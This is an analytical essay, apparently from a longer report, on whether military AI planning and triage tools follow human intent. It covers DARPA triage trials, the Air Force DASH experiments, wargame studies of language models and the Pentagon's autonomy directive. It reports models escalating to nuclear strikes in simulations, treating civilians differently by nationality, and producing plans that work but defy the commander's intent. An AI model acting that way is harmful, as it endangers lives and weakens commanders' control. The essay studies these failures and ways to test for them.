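People can be willing to delegate to a bad decision-maker. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) had 263 civilians without medical training judge an AI's triage choices. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. The participants knew little about triage, so their agreement with the AI was poor evidence that it was right, but it still raised their trust. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI, so they may do little to warn people when they and the AI are both wrong.

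Medics know far more, and agreement with a good medic is some evidence of a good decision. But a medic might trust an AI for sharing their prejudices as well as their skill, and a measure of trust can't distinguish the two. In the thief scenario, Mistral, when given no target, treated the more severely injured patient. If the baseline AI in the main evaluation behaved similarly, some participants may have chosen their matched AI because it gave less weight to medical need.

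*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a sensible decision to delegate to an AI depends on whether it shares your values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions it can take. In the Moment mostly tests whether the AI shares your values. An AI with a medic's exact priorities could still misread a patient's blood pressure and treat the wrong person.

DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. McVay and colleagues describe their work as going beyond competence, which suggests that others should establish competence first. This is a reasonable way to divide the research, as long as nobody treats a high alignment score as a safety test. Researchers could build a serious medical error into some matched AIs and see whether medics still delegated to them.

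### Which priorities may count

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, whichever side they fought on. An army would break the law if it let an AI put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a dying enemy because the medic it was matched to had a high affiliation focus. A high merit focus causes the same problem if the medic blames the enemy soldier for the battle.

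The programs' scenarios are often more careful than this. Dstl describes affiliation as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, when medical need doesn't determine who should be treated first. But the convention also forbids treating the wounded worse because of their nationality. A medic who once treats a comrade before an equally injured enemy may just have had to pick someone, but software that always does so is applying a policy that the army would have to defend.

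Cohn and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own attributes, since an AI with a strong quality-of-life focus might give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. They also warn that copying one person's style could make a system's results drift from medical standards, and they want ethical rules and military doctrine to limit how far an AI can follow its user.

One way to do this is to apply the rules as constraints and use the profile only to choose among the remaining options. In the thief scenario, a rule to treat the more urgent patient first would remove the bystander option, and every medic's AI would treat the thief. If the injuries were equally urgent, the profile would decide, unless the rules also banned choosing by merit or affiliation, in which case the AI might have to choose at random. With strict rules, a medic's profile would mostly matter for questions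 such as whether to keep searching for casualties. Cohn and colleagues recommend such limits, but their experiments didn't test whether medics would still prefer a matched AI that had to obey them.

The limits also don't settle whose profile the AI should use when several would be legal. Suppose a medic would rather stay with current patients, the commander wants the whole area searched before dark, and a medical policy requires a quick first check of every casualty before anyone gets longer treatment. An AI matched to the medic would get a high alignment score but act against the commander's wishes. The score couldn't reveal this specification error.

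Turek wanted adjustable AI because commander's intent changes, but Cohn and colleagues describe the attributes they measure as stable traits, which a new order wouldn't alter. If a commander changes the mission, someone has to change the AI's targets too, and earlier probes of the medic won't help them do it.

The British trials suggest that an AI could instead be matched to an experienced medic. Dstl hopes that such a medic's principles could guide less experienced people, letting them treat larger groups faster. That would spread good judgment more widely than matching the AI to each user. But if people trust an AI more when it shares their priorities, novices might be reluctant to follow one matched to an expert whose priorities differ from theirs, even when the expert is right.

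Personal safety is one example of why it matters whose priorities an AI copies. If a medic is willing to run through gunfire to reach a casualty, an AI that copies that medic's low concern for safety when directing someone else exposes that person to a risk the medic accepted only for themselves.

DARPA told companies in 2025 that "we need to understand what to align to", and it was then seeking more research on which attributes predict trust. The program has had a separate group for legal, moral and ethical questions from the beginning. The need for answers is growing because the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions to AI with no human supervising them. Kitware is extending the work to cybersecurity, where an AI might have to choose between shutting down a network to protect its secrets and keeping it running for the people who depend on it. The network's owner,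 its users and the operator on duty could disagree about which to choose.

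## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: checking AI battle plans

DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) is a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each one, software teams spend a week or two writing AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force then compares how people perform with and without the tools. In DARPA's triage experiments, people could consider an AI's decisions one at a time, but in the July 2025 DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 proposals in an hour, far more than anyone could read.

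The series uses an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) explains that the three decisions the Air Force tested in 2025 follow one another.

| Experiment | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| DASH-1, April | What could we do about this object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it? |
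| DASH-2, July | Which available weapon should destroy this target? |
| DASH-3, September | What other support does the attack need, and in what order should everything happen? |

In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their usual tools, then a similar one with AI. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that decisions took a seventh of the time with AI, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The AI run came second, so practice may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain a seven-fold difference.

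### Ten plans in eight seconds

Choosing weapons in DASH-2 was complicated. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained that a single target might need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The AI tools offered a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the DASH team, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from these figures that the AI produced plans about 400 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, gave different figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), saying that the AI made recommendations 16 times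 faster and produced 30 times as many. The two officers may have been describing different parts of the experiment, but the Air Force hasn't published the data needed to check this.

The Air Force's announcement, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance". But General Claude said that some of the AI's plans weren't completely viable, and gave The War Zone an example, reported in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather, which could stop the sensor from finding the target.

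Both statements can be true. If people often make mistakes on a task, an AI with the same error rate does too. If it makes 30 times as many proposals, it also makes 30 times as many bad ones.

Choosing the infrared weapon may have been the result of a small specification error. If the developers' formula for choosing weapons had no term for cloud, the tool followed the formula correctly and still picked the wrong weapon. General Claude thought two weeks was too little time to build in all the right factors and checks.

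For one vendor, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. One fault must therefore have caused at least two-thirds of that vendor's bad recommendations. Engineers can correct all of these with one fix, but until they do, if the tool gives a commander ten alternatives, several may fail for the same reason.

### The best tool against the people

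In DASH-3, the AI tools and the people had to produce whole plans. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each approach has different risks and needs its own combination of refuelling, intelligence, cyber support and attacks on air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted.

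The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, while AI tools could produce plans in under a minute. The organizers watched for hallucinations, or invented information, and saw none.

Ohlund explained several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

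- **Unfamiliar problems:** Most of the participants had trained for Air Force operations in the air, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- **Deliberate stress:** They had an hour to solve the problems, and the organizers kept them under pressure.
- **Substitute data:** Real weapons data is classified, so everyone used unclassified approximations. The participants normally work with the real figures.
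- **A cleaned briefing package:** The company with the 97% score had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software.

Both sides received about 20 pages to read beforehand, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered much of this, while the best tools retained all of it. This advantage would matter in a war, where staffs also have to absorb new information quickly.

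The cleaned package is a more serious problem for the comparison, because a developer who translates prose into terms a program can use has already done some of the work of interpreting it. If the translated passages included the commander's intent, the result doesn't show that the tool could have interpreted it without that help. A company might have no time for such preparation when a new order arrives an hour before a battle.

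The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human operators overall. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes Ohlund as saying that both junior and senior operators rotated through the experiment. Comparing the best tool with the best crew would probably have shown a smaller gap. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage.

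The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organizers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. It is unclear whether they introduced the kind of cloud that would have made an infrared weapon a poor choice, so DASH-3 may not have tested for the best-known error from DASH-2.

Even so, 97% is a very good score, and the gap is large. The experiment suggests that AI can handle many details at once better than a stressed crew working outside its specialty. It is much weaker evidence that AI would do better than an experienced crew planning an ordinary airstrike.

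### Workable plans and wanted plans

The Air Force hasn't published a definition of "viable and tactically valid" or said who applied it. The closest published criteria are in the contract notice for DASH-3, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025). It says the experiment would examine how many decisions the teams missed, how fast and accurate the teams were, and how much confidence operators had in the solutions. The laboratory would assess the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience.

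An earlier trial of the same task, in September 2024, gives some idea of what these words mean. Members of the team that runs DASH judged the tools, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. To assess completeness, they checked whether a tool had ignored options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". If the same team graded DASH-3, it was judging its own project. This would matter less if the graders didn't know which plans came from AI, but the Air Force hasn't said whether they knew.

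Henley describes the goal of a battle plan as a sequence of actions that aligns with the commander's intent. The measures in the notice don't include how well a plan fits that intent, and the Air Force has published no score for it. The graders may have considered it when they judged tactical validity, but nobody outside the project can tell.

A plan can easily be workable without being what the commander wants. Suppose a disabled ship is drifting towards a hostile coast, enemy patrol boats are approaching it, and the commander's intent is to save the ship and its crew without widening the conflict. In one plan, aircraft sink the boats before they arrive. The aircraft have enough fuel, the right weapons and a clear route. In another, a destroyer moves between the boats and the ship while a tug tows the ship away, but the tug the planner chose is too slow.

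A grader who checks only whether the plans would work would pass the first plan and fail the second. But the first plan would probably start the wider fight that the commander wants to avoid, and the second needs only a faster tug to be exactly right. A tool could score 97% for viability by producing plans like the first.

Viability is a yes-or-no goal, so it can't be used to rank the plans that meet it. According to Ohlund, the DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation, but the Air Force hasn't reported whether commanders agreed with the ranking. The same information is missing for the Army's COA-GPT experiment.

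The Air Force could easily test this by giving a tool the same 20 pages twice and changing only the intent, from saving the ship above all else to avoiding a wider conflict. If the same plan came first both times, the tool might not be using the intent.

### A hundred hours of checking

After DASH-2, General Claude said that people would have to check AI plans for the foreseeable future. The work could add up quickly. If 70% of 6,000 proposals are valid, the number of bad ones is

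6,000 × (1 − 0.70) = 1,800.

Nobody knows in advance which 1,800 they are, so someone has to check all 6,000. At one minute each, that takes 100 hours, so a tool that produces 6,000 proposals an hour would keep 100 reviewers busy. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 70% figure comes from one vendor, which may not be one of the two that produced so many proposals.

A better tool would produce fewer bad proposals, but checking every proposal would take just as long. Even at 97% validity, with only 180 bad proposals, finding them all would still take 100 hours.

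A commander doesn't need every proposal, though. The 6,000 proposals covered about 20 problems, or roughly 300 each. If 70% are valid and the proposals come in random order, a reviewer who stops at the first valid one reads an average of 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 per problem. At one minute per proposal, that takes about 29 minutes for all 20 problems. Finding three valid options for each problem takes about 86 minutes, which two reviewers could split and finish within an hour.

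Checking also reduces the AI's speed advantage. In DASH-2, the AI produced ten plans in 8 seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, making the AI about 400 times as fast per plan. If each plan took a minute to check, the total time would be just over 10 minutes for the AI's ten plans and 19 minutes for the people's three. The AI would then be about six times as fast, which is still very useful.

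One minute may be too little time to catch the infrared weapon, because a reviewer has to know what kind of sensor it carries and look up the cloud over the target. Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge the tool's most original suggestions. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, valued the idea of options that battle managers wouldn't otherwise think of, such as using a satellite to investigate an object instead of putting an aircraft in danger. But Mucheberger admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. A reviewer who doesn't know what a satellite can see will struggle to judge whether such a plan would work.

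Suppose reviewers approve every valid proposal and catch 80% of the bad ones. They would approve 4,200 valid proposals and 360 bad ones, so about one approved proposal in 13 would be bad. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, they would approve only 36 bad proposals, as long as they stayed equally alert. But only about one in 33 of the proposals they reviewed would be bad, and the Patriot crews' experience suggests that people check less carefully when a machine is usually right.

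### Cutting the pile down

Software can do some of the checking. Engineers can write a rule that rejects any proposal to use infrared weapons in thick cloud, and a computer can apply it to all 6,000 proposals. Similar rules can check fuel, range, timing and forbidden areas. In the example above, a rule that caught the fault behind two-thirds of the bad proposals would remove 1,200 of them and leave 600.

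Rules catch only the faults that somebody thought of, and they depend on correct data. If the weather report is six hours old, a plan may pass even though its weapon can no longer detect the target. A rule about fuel also doesn't test whether the commander wants the attack.

A simulation can catch problems that no single rule describes, such as two aircraft needing the same tanker at once, but only if it models what causes them. In a project on automatically judging courses of action, DARPA (2025) wanted fast models for war games and planned to measure their accuracy against the data or simulations that companies had used to build them. A model could match its original simulation perfectly and still approve the infrared weapon if that simulation had no clouds.

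Ranking lets reviewers start with the highest-scoring proposals, but a fault in the scoring can push bad proposals to the top. Suppose an aircraft with an infrared missile can attack in 10 minutes, and one with a radar-guided missile needs 25. A formula that favours speed and ignores cloud puts the infrared attack first even when cloud blocks the infrared missile but not the radar-guided one. The first few proposals could be much worse than the 70% average, and a reviewer who reads only those might never see the radar-guided attack.

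The top ten plans may also be nearly identical, with the aircraft taking off a minute earlier or later. Software could group similar plans and show one from each group, but this could hide a small but important difference, such as a route that passes over a neutral country. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), a study of planning support for ground combat, lists how best to group results for a decision-maker as an open question. The DASH-3 notice suggested a hypergraph, a network diagram in which one link can join several things, such as all the aircraft in a plan.

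Sampling is better for judging a tool than for approving its plans. Checking 100 randomly chosen proposals takes 100 minutes and estimates a validity rate of around 70% to within about 9 percentage points. Sampling is also good for finding common faults. A fault that affects a fifth of proposals has about a 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 20. But, as with reviews of an AI's games, a small sample will usually miss a rare fault, and even a good result doesn't show whether the plan in front of the commander is sound.

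These methods work best together. An Air Force team could sample a tool's output before an operation to find its common faults, write rules against them, and then have people check a few different highly ranked plans. These reviewers would still need to know the commander's intent, because the automatic checks mostly remove plans that wouldn't work.

### DASH in 2026

Ohlund said none of the companies' tools in DASH-3 was ready for operational use, although the Pentagon has since put other planning agents into service. In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three decisions from 2025 in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One company's tool identified what to act on, a second company's tool matched weapons to it, and a third company's tool built the plan.

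Errors can compound when tools are connected. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one, then the final plan is right only about 73% of the time (0.9³). A reviewer who sees only the plan may also have trouble telling which tool caused an error.

The participants tested the AI's reasoning and reported its limitations to developers sitting behind them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that the volume and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week, but gives no figures for quality. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six tasks in that time. This is one person's estimate, and the team had also had a week's practice, but it is close to the six-fold advantage calculated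 above.

The data analysis was still under way in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Ohlund wants the computers to consider every possible combination of forces so that battle managers can give a commander the best "menu of decisions". A commander who sees only this menu can't tell whether it omits a better plan.

The next DASH, also in July, dealt with positioning and supplying forces. Companies had to build tools for weighing trade-offs and anticipating the enemy's response, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026). The laboratory's software measured each run in real time and showed the results to operators and vendors, which should help them find faults sooner. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no validity scores.

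Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems may have many workable plans, so the commander's priorities should matter more in choosing between them. The July scenarios also included changes to the rules of engagement during the fight. These changes may forbid a plan that has already been approved, so someone has to check the approved plans again as well as the new ones.

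## Language models and human experts in simulated crises

The Air Force has not published a score for how well DASH's AI plans fit the commander's intent. Researchers outside the armed forces have studied a similar question with wargames. They put a language model in a simulated crisis, give it a role, aims in ordinary English and usually a list of actions, and compare its choices with what people did or would expect. These instructions are the model's specification, so a surprising choice may show that they left something out.

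A surprising choice may also occur because the game's scoring rewards it, the list of options lacks a better one, or the model has tendencies that would show under almost any wording. The cause matters because a headquarters can reword its orders, but that won't correct a model's tendency to attack first.

### Eight nations, one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented nations over 14 days. In each run, a single model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, played all eight nations. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a second language model described the consequences. The researchers told the models that they were making military and foreign-policy decisions for their nations, and that their actions would have "real-world consequences".

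All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly. The simulated nations tended to build up their forces against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Most models escalated even when the game began without a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. The worry is therefore mainly about rare, violent outliers.

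The wording of the nations' goals may explain this behaviour. The goals sometimes conflicted, and some nations wanted to change the world order, so a model may have armed its nation to pursue its goal. Running the game with eight nations that were all content with the existing order would help to separate the effect of the goals from the models' own tendencies. The second language model may also have contributed, since an alarming account of one day's events could push every nation towards force the next day. The scoring can't explain the behaviour, because Rivera and colleagues calculated their escalation scores only after each run.

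The study had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have been calmer.

### The same crisis for people and models

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same game to 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In the game, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan, and its commander asks to use a new AI-controlled defence system. Each team recommends rules for opening fire. The system then kills Chinese crew members by mistake, and the team recommends a response. Over the two moves there are 21 possible actions. The President gives three priorities, in order of importance:

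1. Keep American sailors and troops alive
2. Limit damage to the carrier group's ships
3. "Avoid escalating crisis with China"

For each setup, every model simulated 80 games by teams of six people.

The human teams and the models both changed their choices when China became more aggressive, but not when the AI weapon became more accurate. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

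A count of matching actions gives opening fire the same weight as gathering intelligence, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 was the safest substitute for an expert. GPT-3.5 was 23 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to recommend firing at nearby Chinese vessels, and 52 points more likely to recommend calling up reserves or starting a draft. It also recommended calling up reserves or starting a draft more often than people did.

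A match here also means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, they could have missed a gap of up to about 18 percentage points for an action that half the teams choose.

The study's measure of aggressiveness has a similar weakness. It subtracts the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones, so ordering foreign intelligence collection raises the score as much as invading does. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

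### Orders that made a model shoot

Lamparth and colleagues then removed the President's priorities from the models' briefing. Two of the three priorities were to protect Americans and their ships, and the third was to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 was 17 percentage points more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels when it had the priorities than when it didn't. GPT-4 didn't recommend firing more often when it had them, but it was 24 percentage points less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon.

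The ranking may explain this. If sailors' lives strictly come first, even a small gain in their safety outweighs any amount of escalation. A model that expects the sailors to be safer if they fire first is following the order as written, and the specification is at fault. But opening fire could start a war that kills far more sailors, so one could argue that the model misjudged the consequences, which would be an execution error. The human teams always had the list of priorities, so it is unclear whether it made them more willing to shoot too.

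Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. But asking a model to write out the team's discussion before choosing led it to choose more actions, and more aggressive ones. A staff officer who asks a planning tool to write out a discussion of the options first may therefore get a different recommendation.

These models are several generations old. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to improve the quality of the discussions, but doubted that the unpredictable preferences would go away.

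### A game that rewards escalation

The best-known study of newer models is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description.

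Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. That figure appears to include every choice numbered 450 or higher, two of which are threats, so actual strikes may have been somewhat rarer. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

The scoring gave the models little reason to back down. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game, and civilian deaths had no effect on who won. If one side uses a tactical nuclear weapon (450) and the other launches a conventional assault (80), the gap is 370. If the second side proposes a ceasefire (−15) instead, the gap is 465, and under a simple proportional rule it loses about a quarter more territory. The models could see the territory change, so they could learn that backing down lost them ground.

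Payne's briefings also pushed towards force, some much harder than others.

| Scenario | Words from the briefing | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance | "appearing weak or indecisive will trigger a cascade of defections" | None | 125–250 |
| Power transition | "Appearing weak will accelerate your decline" | None | 175–450 |
| Resources | "winner takes all" | 15 turns | 450–725 |
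| Standoff | "a major strategic defeat" | 12 turns | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | "all options must be considered" | 20 turns | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | "Success requires decisive nuclear action" | 15 turns | 950–1,000 |

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. It never deliberately chose all-out war (1,000). It chose 950 once and 725 once, and a random mechanism that Payne had included to imitate accidents raised both to 1,000. Gemini did choose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a first-strike game. That was an appalling choice, but Gemini was hardly disobeying its instructions, since the briefing had called for "decisive nuclear action."

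Since the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the wording. But the resource briefing describes no threat to either side's survival, and GPT-5.2 still escalated further there than it usually did without a deadline. A deadline also changes what the scoring rewards. The game ended when time ran out and the side with more territory won, so a nuclear strike on the last turn could win the game without the risk of retaliation it would carry in a real war.

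The model made a difference too. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini, with the same scoring and options, reached the threat of strikes on cities within 16 turns. However, each of these pairings played the scenario only once, and Payne had no human players for comparison. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also notes that Payne didn't use the companies' top models.

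### Changing one thing at a time

Several researchers have since tried to find out why models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even if Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red the objective of resolving the dispute "on its terms", the models used nuclear weapons. The players wrote their own moves, so a restrictive menu of moves can't have caused the escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

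Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, fixed everything except the final decision. A model advises a country that can destroy a defenceless rival and win at once. The prompt includes "Your leadership expects you to WIN" but doesn't mention civilians or any other downside of launching, so the model has to supply the antigoal itself.

GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs, even when its side was already winning easily. Claude Opus 4.6, with an English prompt, launched in 90% of runs when the alternative was losing and in none otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions depended on the language. When its side was comfortably ahead, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese or French. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Two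 headquarters in an alliance that work in different languages could therefore give the same model the same order and get opposite advice.

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 scenarios, with no game to win, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though it recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

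Part of the contrast with Payne is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

The remaining difference between 47% and 95% could come from Payne's scoring, its briefings, the opponents' provocations or the choice of models.

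Jensen and colleagues also tested the answer choices by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, where the only other options were to cooperate or not. All 14 of those answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Without the added option, some of those models might have looked opposed to arms control.

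Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 4 to 8 points for three of the eight models. Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect, with an average rate of 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea. The gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias.

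Doctrine is a less convincing explanation for the results of an informal test of current models in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). In the scenario, a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern.

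### From a game to a headquarters

These results don't show how often a model would recommend a reckless plan in a real headquarters. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches a strike in a game might refuse to recommend one in a real crisis. Rivera's models escalated even though they had been told the consequences were real, but they were older models in a different game.

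Human players don't face real consequences either, and League and Dawson think games push people towards action more than reality does. The experts in Lamparth's study mostly had an American perspective. Experts also disagree with each other, so a model's departure from their average may be a mistake, or it may be a reasonable choice that a minority of them would make. A model that matches the average expert still may not match a particular commander, which is the problem DARPA's triage program worked on.

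Wargames are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a model sacrifices something the commander cares about in even one game, either the text of its goals permits the sacrifice or the model doesn't follow the text. But even a hundred good games don't show that the next crisis will go well. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, likewise argues that wargames should serve as stress tests for models, but not as proof that a model is safe to use in planning.

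### Rewording the order

In one such stress test, a headquarters could give its planning tool the same scenario several times, word the commander's intent differently each time, and check whether the plan changes. If two wordings mean the same thing to the commander, the plan should stay the same. The headquarters could run this test without agreeing on the best plan.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested how much language models' answers vary when a briefing on a simulated Taiwan crisis is reworded. They wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in the briefing, combined them into 20 equivalent versions, and had the models answer in their own words. They then measured how far the answers differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 usually means unrelated.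 Even with the models' randomness set to zero, the answers differed more than paraphrases of one recommendation would.

But the models' answers varied even more when they were given the same wording several times at the normal level of randomness. In one answer, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, but in another it recommended speeding up the delivery of automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against the militia. Jensen and colleagues found similar inconsistency in newer models, which were asked each crisis question five times and gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions.

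A headquarters therefore has to know how much its tool's recommendations vary between runs of the same order before it attributes a difference to the wording. Suppose a tool recommends the flank march in 18 of 20 runs with the original order and in 11 of 20 with a reworded one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the staff should look for the phrase responsible. With five runs of each order, a result of all five runs against three would be very weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large 44% of the time.

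The officers should decide beforehand which differences matter, such as who fires first or which border the force crosses. Two plans could score as nearly identical on a measure of text similarity even if one has an extra sentence authorizing a strike. The officers should also check separately for rare, grave choices, because 20 runs will usually miss a strike that the tool recommends 2% of the time. Software can run the scenario hundreds of times and flag every recommended strike.

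A tool that ignores the commander's intent would pass the rewording test, so the staff also needs to change the intent, as in the drifting-ship example, and check whether the plan changes. A stable plan can still be a bad one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to Jensen's crisis questions but also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

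## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and its planning agents of 2026

A headquarters can choose whether to test a planning tool by rewording its orders. The US military does have a binding rule about whether machines act as their commanders intend, but it covers weapons. The rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Since 2023, the Pentagon has renamed itself the Department of War and begun giving commanders AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

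The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

### Intentions a weapon can check

The directive requires tests, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other factors that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

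Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar so that helicopters can fly past it. The drone is allowed to search a square 10 km across for 30 minutes. It can check both limits with a satellite receiver and a clock, and turn back before it exceeds either. But if the helicopters take another route, the attack has lost its purpose, and nothing in the drone's instructions would make it stop or ask. The rule protects only the intentions written into the specification. The rule would probably not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the aircraft's track met Patriot's criteria for a missile.

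A target can become ambiguous even after it has been selected. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Under the directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. If someone raised the question beforehand, a commander could settle it with one sentence in the order.

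The directive's definitions cover more than its clause on intentions does. An "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the commander's intent allows, so a weapon can fail even if it hits the right target. "Failure" includes not performing "as intended or designed", which covers specification and execution errors. The directive comes closest to requiring antigoals in its rule that, before a weapon enters formal development, senior officials must verify that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that isn't a target, in line with the commander's and operator's intent.

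The Pentagon's rule treats the intentions of commanders and operators as if they were the same. They may differ, for example when a commander wants to keep a border quiet but an operator wants to destroy a launcher that has just fired. The operator enters the settings, even though the commander has the authority.

### Testing, controls and review

Operational tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. This is a much harder standard than the one the Army used for COA-GPT, whose simulated enemy followed fixed routes. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, which would often be the visible sign of a specification error.

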